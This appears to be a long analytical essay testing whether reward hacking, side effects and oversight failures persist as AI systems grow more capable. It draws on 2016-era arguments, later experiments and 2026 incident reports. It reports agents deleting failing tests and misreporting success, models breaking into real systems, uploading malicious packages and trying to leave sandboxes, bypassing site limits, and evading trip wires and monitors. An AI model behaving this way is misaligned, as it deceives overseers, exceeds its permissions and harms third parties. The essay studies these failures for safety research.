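In the AAAI submission that MIRI excerpted, Stephen Smith warned that autonomous systems can make decisions faster, and on a broader scale, than people can monitor. He pointed to the "arms race" in high-speed trading and suggested that governments consider limits on speed and scale. Suppose a trading program is rewarded for monthly profit, and earns it by taking a risk that goes wrong once in ten years. Its owners could be pleased with it for nine years. The program needn't be any cleverer than the robot. It does more harm because of where people have deployed it, and because nobody is measuring the long-term risk. The damage can be slight when someone does measure how a system is failing. Amodei and colleagues noted that a company can catch an obviously broken ad system in testing, or replace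 it after temporarily losing some revenue.

Present-day software agents are AI systems that write and change computer code over many steps. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent assigned to update a set of tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. The agent couldn't get one test to pass, so it deleted the test and reported that it had updated them all. This is the same kind of failure as hiding the mess under the rug. However, two of the argument's premises now need extra support.

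One is the premise that a system optimises the objective its designers wrote. For that job, a user typed a request and nobody wrote an objective function. The agent had been trained on one, but that training was already over. NIST, the US standards agency, warns developers who use reinforcement learning to design training tasks carefully, so that models don't settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This can explain the deleted test only if habits that were rewarded in training carry over to new tasks that nobody is scoring. There is some evidence that they do. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found this kind of gaming without any further training on its tasks.

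The other is the premise that the trouble comes from an incomplete description of what people want. The cleaning robot has no concept of cheating, but in some of the sessions Zhang studied, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them anyway. A fuller description of the user's wishes would not obviously have helped, since the agents seem to have had the relevant information already.

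The last level is a system more capable than the people who oversee it. Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, gave the example of a party planner in *Scalable AI control*, an essay on the technical explainer site Arbital. A user rewards an AI system for good party plans. Once the system is much better at planning parties than the user is at judging plans, it earns more reward for a plan that looks good than for one that would be good. The reward again fails to match what the user wants, but this time nobody who could correct the system can tell.

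*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) added a stronger assumption. It imagines a system that can represent its programmers' beliefs and desires, and that has worked out that they would repair a faulty objective if they found one. The system then has an incentive to conceal the fault, because a repaired system would probably not achieve the current objective. The robot example doesn't support this, since a robot that switches off its camera hides the dirt only from itself. To hide a defect from its programmers, a system needs a goal it would protect and an understanding of the people who might change that goal. Meeting these conditions doesn't settle whether it could also gain power or do irreversible harm.

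In each example, from the robot to the party planner, a system optimizes a measure that stands in for a purpose, and the measure and the purpose diverge. The examples have fairly little else in common. Capability affects who notices the failure, how much damage happens first, and whether the system has any reason to hide what it did. It may also affect how often the failure happens. Taylor and colleagues argued that a better video game player can be *less* likely to play as its programmers intended, because it is better at finding glitches that produce a high score. They also pointed out that people want learning systems precisely because such systems find solutions nobody thought of.

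### Three amplifiers

Amodei and colleagues accepted that capability could affect how serious the problems are. They named three trends that they thought made safety research more necessary, calling each a "possible amplifier". The first was reinforcement learning, which ties a system's actions closely to its surroundings. The second was the move toward more complex agents and environments, which offer more things to break and more ways to cheat. The third was increasing autonomy. A speech recogniser that only gives its output to a person can do relatively little harm, but a system that directly controls an industrial process can do harm that people may not be able to correct.

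They added that safety problems can exist without any of these trends. This is true, but it supports only the claim that the problems exist. Whether they deserve work now depends on how serious they are or will become. Someone who expected AI to remain at the level of speech recognisers could accept that systems optimise the imperfect objectives designers write, sometimes causing harm, and still leave the problem to the companies selling those systems.

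So the argument needs the three trends, already visible in 2016, to continue for a while. This is a much more modest forecast than one of superintelligence. Amodei, for example, told Conn's listeners that Google had begun to use machine learning to control the power in its data centres. Autonomy also isn't strictly a matter of capability, since a company can put a crude program in charge of a chemical plant or allow a highly capable one only to give advice.

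Christiano was more open about this in an essay published on Arbital than in the paper he co-wrote. In the essay, he considered studying problems that existing systems already have, and liked that such problems are almost guaranteed to be real. But he also thought people could mostly fix the failures of the time with ad hoc measures, and that the case for calling these problems important "probably does rest on some kind of argument about the future." That argument need not involve I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine.

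If all three trends go far enough, the result begins to resemble the scenarios in Bostrom's book. Amodei, who three years earlier had found Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example implausible, made this connection himself in the discussion that Conn recorded. He said that many of the long-term risks were instances of the paper's problems, particularly side effects and reward hacking, and that those problems in a system more powerful than people would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes.

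Taylor and colleagues imagine researchers asking an AI system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The researchers would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but less happy with one that spreads robotic laboratories across the planet and does great harm to the biosphere. This is the same failure as the broken vase on a larger scale, because the objective includes only the cure.

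Bostrom seems to have seen the overlap too. His 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI excerpted, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics for long-term concerns, including scalable oversight and reward hacking. A third was interruptibility, or how to remove a system's incentive to resist human interference. Amodei and colleagues mentioned that problem in passing but didn't include it among their five. The resemblance between the two literatures roughly ends there, since a cleaning robot can break a vase without having any reason to resist being switched off.

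### Whether remedies persist too

Suppose reward hacking really does occur at every level of capability. It could still be true that one remedy works at all of them, or that every level needs a new remedy which people must find in time. With *R* for a remedy and *c* for a level of capability, the difference is one of order:

- A universal remedy: ∃*R* ∀*c* (*R* works at *c*)
- A series of remedies: ∀*c* ∃*R* (*R* works at *c*)

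The argument from imperfect objectives doesn't establish whether one remedy would work at every level of capability, different levels would need different remedies, or some levels would have no remedy. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to protect people from advanced AI by experimenting on weak systems.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the limits of several remedies they proposed for reward hacking. One was the trip wire, a loophole that designers leave open on purpose and monitor so that they can stop any agent that uses it. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it, and do something less obvious. Another was to have a second AI system check whether the first deserves its reward, which works only if the checker is, in a subtle sense, more powerful. A third was to train the agent so that it can't understand how its reward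 arises, but Taylor and her co-authors ruled out relying on an agent's ignorance in the long term. Capping the reward removes the attraction of rare, enormous payoffs, but it doesn't stop even the cleaning robot from switching off its camera. Amodei and colleagues only hoped that people could scale up or combine these ideas.

Remedies can also fail when the setting changes. An automated reviewer that rejects a cheat stops it in that piece of work, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents working in teams often copied a cheat after seeing it rejected. Monitoring may also be getting harder. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that make it possible are weakening.

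In his Arbital essay, Christiano responded to this worry by asking for *scalable* methods of control, which "continue to work" as AI systems become more capable and preferably work better. He wasn't satisfied with methods that eventually break down or need constant innovation to keep pace. He thought a button that lets the user reward the system after each task would be fine for weak systems but not scalable, because a stronger system may do better by manipulating, deceiving or threatening the user.

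His other example shows that a scalable method has to stay competitive as well as safe. If engineers train a car to copy human drivers, it also learns their delay of a few hundred milliseconds in reacting to brake lights. The car doesn't become more dangerous as AI improves, but it falls behind cars that pursue the goals of driving directly, which gives people a reason to abandon the method that kept it under control.

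To test a method, Christiano imagined a system that simply picks whatever output earns the highest reward, and asked whether the method would still work. The test doesn't depend on when such a system might arrive. He stressed that it wasn't a prediction, and his own guess was that things would turn out fine even if nobody made a special effort on control. He compared himself to an engineer at a car company who works on the safety of a future model even though he is confident the finished car will be safe.

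He also wrote that AI doesn't advance along a single scale of capability, so a method can scale only with respect to some particular kind of progress. He would start with simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better optimisation. A method could need some extra work at each step, as long as it didn't depend on insights nobody had yet had. This is a considerably weaker goal than finding a remedy for every level of capability, and much easier to work on.

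In November 2016 Christiano gave a reason to expect that research on existing methods would carry over to more capable systems. He argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, which could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would apply far more computing power to known techniques such as reinforcement learning. He put the chance of this above 10%. If it happened, researchers might learn little along the way that made it easier to align the system, meaning to get it to do what people want. They could therefore start work on alignment at once, and would have a much weaker excuse for waiting until they knew what powerful AI would look like.

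This is a good reply to Ng's complaint that nobody could work on the problem productively so far in advance, but it rests on a guess about how people will build AGI. Christiano also thought that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years. Some MIRI researchers made a similar bet on methods, and MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. The bet has done well so far, since the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks and developers still use reinforcement learning to train them.

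### Critch's objection and the reply to it

Andrew Critch of MIRI shared Muehlhauser's worry that the usual way of finding remedies would stop working. In his 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI excerpted, he observed that machine learning researchers often find it faster to build something and see what happens than to reason from first principles. He considered this useful for the time being, but thought nobody should approach superintelligent machines with a "try-it-and-see methodology". He wanted a theory that would let people reason about such a machine before running it, even as a test.

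Critch could accept everything about imperfect objectives and still make this objection, because it concerns how people learn. Building and testing works when a failed test does little harm and a passed test is informative. With a very powerful system, a failed test could do real damage, and a passed test might show only that the system behaves well when it has nothing to gain by behaving badly. The later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes this difficulty: people can check that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, but they need the good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones.

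The usual reply is that experience with weak systems is still the best preparation. The White House argued in its October 2016 report, in a passage that MIRI reprinted, that the best way to build capacity for speculative long-term risks is to attack the milder security, privacy and safety risks that people already see, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Amodei similarly told Conn's listeners that he thought researchers who stick to existing kinds of systems for now will be better equipped if the extreme scenarios come up.

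I think this reply is right as a comparison. Experiments can't correct a theory of superintelligent machines until someone builds one, and the theorists could spend years on the wrong kind of machine. Critch also recommended that machine learning researchers adopt the habits of computer security experts, who spend much of their time breaking into their own systems. That recommendation favors practical work too, because researchers can do this only with systems they have.

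But whether the best available preparation is good enough depends partly on how AI advances. Researchers who use trip wires on weak agents will gradually learn which agents recognise them, and can stop relying on them in time. This works only if some agents recognise a trip wire sometimes but not always, and those agents are around long enough for someone to notice. If capability jumps past that stage, the trip wires will have worked on every agent until the first one that recognises them, and that agent's test results will look the same as the others'.

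## Measurements of how failures change as AI systems become more capable

One premise of the argument from imperfect objectives was that the failures don't depend on how capable a system is. An agent that suddenly recognises trip wires is a problem for that argument. In 2016 the evidence for the premise was mostly thought experiments about a cleaning robot, but researchers have since tested it on real systems. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others, worked on early systematic tests.

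Suppose a developer builds three systems, each more capable than the last, and counts how often each one cheats at its task. The results could follow four patterns:

- **Constant:** the systems cheat 5%, 5% and 5% of the time.
- **Growing:** 1%, 5% and 20%.
- **Shrinking:** 20%, 5% and 1%.
- **Threshold:** 0%, 0% and 20%.

Only the constant pattern is strictly neutral, but the 2016 agenda doesn't require strict neutrality. A growing failure suits it just as well, since researchers can study it in weak systems before it becomes serious. A shrinking failure weakens the case for safety research, because developers will mostly eliminate it by building better systems. A threshold failure is a problem for the agenda's method, because researchers can't distinguish it from a nonexistent failure until the third system arrives.

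### Early experiments on imperfect rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulations. The agents controlled cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Each simulation had a true reward, representing what the designer wants, but the researchers trained the agents on a somewhat different proxy reward. They tried nine proxies in all and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

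In one traffic simulation, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small neural networks let a car from the on-ramp join the highway, which slows the other cars a little, while larger networks keep the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are going 60 miles an hour and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 50, the average speed is 50. If it never merges, the average is 19 × 60 / 20 = 57, so the reward is higher even though the car's passengers never get to work.

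For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size because the agent had switched to a different strategy, as the traffic agent did. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that extrapolating from smaller agents isn't enough to catch such cases. Amodei and his co-authors were right that the flaw in the objective is present at every level of capability, but the behaviour that exploits it may be absent at some levels.

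Two of the five declines are debatable, though, because some governments and patients would prefer the larger agents. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because the researchers counted the political damage from acting before the public could see an outbreak. The larger insulin agent reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

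For the other four proxies, larger networks did no harm, and in one case they helped. In that case, the proxy rewarded a Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Network size is only one kind of capability, though. Another Riverraid proxy, which penalised jerky flying too lightly, did no harm as networks grew, but true reward eventually fell when an agent trained for longer.

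A designer who checked the proxies in advance would have learned little, because most correlated strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad agents automatically, using detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already approved. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

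Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar divergence in language models. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, because asking people every time is too expensive. For the same reason, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models.

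They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the answers from where they started by a distance *d*. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true reward *R* followed a simple formula in each case:

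- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α measures how much optimisation initially raises the true reward, and β measures how quickly the small reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. For best-of-*n*, the distance *d* depends only on *n*, since *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table shows results for made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

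| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True reward (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-*n* formula peaks at *d* = α/2β, which here is 2, corresponding to about 150 answers. Beyond that point, the small reward model's scores for the chosen answers keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted their results up to *n* = 60,000 well.

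One of their test questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the small reward model picked a sponge. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold reward model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Results from single questions are noisy, however, and out of 30,000 answers the small model picked a pothole, which the gold model also scored highly.

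Gao and colleagues think that β mostly reflects the small reward model's errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. This is the 2016 problem of distributional shift, here causing reward hacking. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the failure shrank as the reward model became more capable.

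"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters to test whether a more capable model exploits its reward model more. The larger one gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. The gold score, which stood in for true reward, peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, and the gap between it and the small reward model's score was nearly the same too. The researchers had thought the larger model might go wrong substantially sooner. That the failure stayed roughly constant is fairly good evidence for neutrality about superintelligence and timelines, although two sizes are not many. The researchers also warned that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward model actively, and that their formulas relating reward to optimisation might fail once models were.

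The result seems to contradict the traffic experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared their two models at the same distance *d*, while Pan and colleagues let every agent find the best strategy it could, and the larger agents could find strategies that the smaller ones couldn't. Together, the experiments suggest that the harm depends mainly on how hard a system searches for reward, and that general competence matters when it improves the search.

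If that is right, developers can limit the harm in a system of any size by limiting the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several such proposals. Stopping at the peak would have no downside, but someone has to know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could see it because they had the gold score. Outside such an experiment, developers would have to ask people, and the reward model was supposed to avoid that expense.

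*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on crude features such as an answer's length, so at least one form of the failure shrinks as models grow. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation.

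### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether more capable models fail less on safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on various safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

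A strong positive correlation means that the problem shrinks as models become more capable. A correlation near zero means that it stays about the same, and a negative one means that it grows. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which AI models grade answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at 81.5%. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted its results on the two benchmarks about as well as the capability score did.

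Ren and colleagues found that scores on many other safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. If capability alone improves a safety score, a company can raise the score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

The correlation across 26 models counts against the 2016 agenda, but less than it seems to, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how good a model's answers seem to whoever judges them. Christiano's party planner, whose plans look better than they are, would score very well on both. Ren and colleagues similarly note that if the dangerous edge cases that worry alignment researchers persist as models improve, these benchmarks don't capture them. The correlation also can't reveal a threshold that none of the 26 models has reached.

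Their more general finding is harder to dismiss. They collected plausible arguments for and against treating various safety topics as distinct from capability, and found that these arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability. The claim that accidents are independent of capability was an argument of this kind.

### Random and systematic errors

The cleaning robot and Bostrom's superintelligence both pursue the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models really fail like that or just behave erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

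error = bias² + variance

If a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, the error is all bias. If its answers are scattered across the options, much of the error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent but about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

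Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy.

A model can become more incoherent without causing more accidents. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though the model makes fewer errors from both bias and variance.

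Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They think this makes research on reward hacking relatively more important. That conclusion would fit the focus on accidents in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." But Hägele and colleagues' method can't detect every kind of failure. In the programming tasks, only failed tests count as errors, so the method would miss an agent that passed by cheating.

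### Failure rates in successive models

By 2026 developers were publishing rates of reward hacking and destructive behaviour in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of one such card, Anthropic gave its models programming problems that had no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of them and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rate fell to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20.0% for Mythos Preview.

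Anthropic also set impossible tasks that involved clicking through ordinary computer programs. On these tasks, the instructions against cheating seem to have backfired with Opus 4.6, whose cheating rate was 31.6% with them and 24.0% without. Mythos Preview's rate was 3.8% with the instructions and 13.3% without.

Destructive actions fell more sharply. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same digest, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview on one test. On a harder test, in which the testers supplied the beginning of a coding session, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

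Anthropic changes its training from one model to the next, partly to reduce these failures, so the falling rates may reflect the company's efforts more than any effect of capability itself. Pan and colleagues could keep the reward fixed and vary only the size of the network, but a series of commercial models doesn't allow that comparison.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, soon after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic announced that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

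Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, after finding a fourth incident. In each case, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's systems, and its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

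These are side effects in much the same sense as the broken vase. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued only the exercise and didn't conceal what they had done. They did harm because they disregarded almost everything else, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding session, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could recognise the danger, but this ability did not prevent the accident. That counts against the hope that side effects will disappear once systems know enough about the world.

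The incidents also fit both sides of the distinction Hägele and colleagues draw. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four runs of its exercise, which is a systematic error. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays, so it seems to have stopped the first time by luck.

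Anthropic then simulated similar situations and tested eight models in them. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, and how often it tried to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to work.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
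| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rate of severely harmful actions fits none of the four patterns. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight systems, has less than half the rate of Mythos 5, although someone who had seen only the results up to Mythos 5 would probably have concluded that capability makes the problem worse. Attempts to leave the sandbox mostly decline as capability increases, with Mythos 5 as an exception.

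The absolute numbers should be read with some caution because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

Anthropic suspects that the differences come mainly from how much reward hacking a model learned in training. In November 2025 it reported that reward hacking learned in training could spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. In 2026 it tested this with a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking.

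That test was a simplified copy of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The model could finish its task only by breaking into a simulated Hugging Face and reading private data. Anthropic made the break-in easy so the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight ordinary models attacked, including Opus 4.8, but the version of Opus 4.8 trained in reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. The difference almost certainly comes from training rather than capability. The result also connects two problems that Amodei and his co-authors treated separately, because a model that learns to game its rewards may become more willing to do damage elsewhere.

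Both companies disclosed further unintended actions by their agents in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

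Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. The form is the clearest side effect of the four. The evasions look more like reward hacking, since the model bypassed a rule that kept it from finishing a task. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

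*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that known examples of reward hacking have typically been benign. The break-ins of 2026 caused harm, though it was limited. They required considerable skill, but Anthropic believes they would not have happened without an open internet connection. This supports the 2016 authors' view that autonomy amplifies accidents.

### Failures that the 2016 list left out

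Some failures seem to appear only above a threshold of capability. A model can't behave better during tests until it can recognise a test, and it can't try to protect its goals from training until it understands that training could change them. Recent models sometimes reason about both. The news site Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested and became somewhat more compliant when it suspected it was, though Anthropic didn't think this was hiding important problems. The 2016 list had no heading for either failure, and experiments on the systems of that year would probably not have revealed them.

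### Which of the five problems proved neutral

Reward hacking is the best example of a problem that doesn't depend on how capable a system is, but only in the sense that it occurs in weak and strong systems alike. It appeared in small simulated drivers, in the language models of 2022 and in the leading models of 2026. Its rate has varied widely. It can rise suddenly when an agent becomes able to find a new trick, and developers can apparently reduce it a great deal by changing the training.

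*Negative side effects* have persisted too. Mythos 5 shows that more capable models don't reliably cause fewer of them, though they don't reliably cause more either. The possible damage has grown since 2016, mainly because people now give agents access to real computer systems.

Scalable oversight has always depended on how capable a system is relative to whoever is checking it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which used the older Opus 4.8, on the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

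More capable AI can also help with oversight. Anthropic looked for further incidents by searching about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, too many for any human team to read. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), agents running on Opus 4.6 outperformed human researchers by a wide margin on an alignment problem, but they also found ways to hack its reward. The problem may stay about the same size if overseers improve as fast as the systems they oversee, but it grows if they fall behind.

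*Distributional shift* probably becomes less of a problem in its simpler forms as systems become more capable. Ren and colleagues cite work on it as an example of research that patches flaws in current systems, and they doubt that such topics are always distinct from general capability. But the incidents of 2026 look like a subtler version of the same problem, in which habits that are acceptable in a simulated exercise become dangerous on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed two of the incidents and asked models whether the systems were real, Mythos 5.1 correctly said so 65% and 79% of the time, compared with between about 0 and 22% for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Despite this large improvement, Mythos 5.1 was still wrong or unsure in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

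There is much less evidence on *safe exploration*. The problem of the wet mop and the socket has probably shrunk because language models already know about such dangers, but it hasn't gone away. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 gave its own machine's target a network address that another machine was using, which cut the target off and made the exercise impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it ended up breaking into other people's computers.

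## Two arguments for acting without knowing when superintelligence will arrive

The experiments since 2016 give researchers a good reason to study reward hacking and side effects in existing systems. But a foundation or a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on the dangers of superintelligence while nobody knows when, or whether, it will arrive. People who wanted early action made two arguments that they thought didn't depend on a date. The *insurance argument* is that a small chance of a very large loss justifies some spending now. The *same-policy argument* is that a government should do much the same things for the next few years whether the fears are right or wrong, so it doesn't have to settle that question first.

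### The insurance argument

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used the insurance argument to justify the long-term half of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the probability that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future "need not be high, merely non-negligible".

They gave two examples of experts who had been too confident that something was impossible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, arguably the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 the British Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, was just as scornful of interplanetary travel. These examples are a good reason not to put the probability of superintelligence at zero, but they don't help anyone choose between 1% and 50%.

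The probability in that sentence also isn't quite the one an insurer would use. A homeowner insures against the fire itself, whereas Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were talking about the chance that AI research succeeds, which most AI researchers hope for. To get the chance of a disaster, a reader has to multiply this by the chance that such an AI would do great harm. Call the product *p*. If *r* is the share of the risk that research would remove, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of the research, then the research is worth paying for when

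*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% and research would reduce that chance by a tenth. The table shows how much a funder should be willing to spend.

| Loss (*L*) | Chance of disaster (*p*) | Share removed (*r*) | Largest justified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 10% | $1 million |
| $100 trillion | 1% | 10% | $100 billion |

A bad industrial accident costs on the order of a billion dollars, and the whole world produces roughly $100 trillion a year. If the probability and the quality of the research are the same, a $100 trillion loss justifies a budget 100,000 times as large as a $1 billion loss does. The mainstream agendas mostly left the size of the loss open. Someone who read "potential pitfalls" in the FLI letter and thought of car crashes could fully accept the insurance argument and conclude that a few researchers were enough.

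The word "non-negligible" has the same problem, because whether a probability is negligible depends on the size of the loss. Most people insuring a house would consider a one-in-a-million chance negligible. But if the loss is $100 trillion and research removes a tenth of the risk, that chance justifies spending $10 million, which is what Musk gave for FLI's grants. If the loss is only $1 billion, the same grants are worth it only if the chance of disaster is at least 10%.

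Research also differs from home insurance, which promises a known sum. A researcher might spend ten years on weak systems and learn nothing that applies to strong ones, in which case *r* is close to zero. Critch's objection to the try-it-and-see method is in effect an argument that *r* is low for most experimental work. So the insurance argument can justify spending on safety in general without settling whether the money should go to the robot-vase kind of research.

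The opposite worry is that the argument justifies too much. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, *L* is so large that even a tiny probability justifies almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark avoided it by asking only for a modest investment. That was sensible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic, and readers who thought they were talking about extinction might reasonably have wondered why they asked for so little.

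Some critics rejected the calculation because nobody could supply the numbers. In a submission to the White House that MIRI excerpted, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms without any quantifiable risk. But the insurance argument requires only a rough lower limit on the probability to justify a small budget. His objection is stronger against large budgets, because without estimates of *p* and *L*, nobody can tell whether the right amount is $1 million or $100 billion.

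### Etzioni's survey, and the reply from Dafoe and Russell

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey for Etzioni to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

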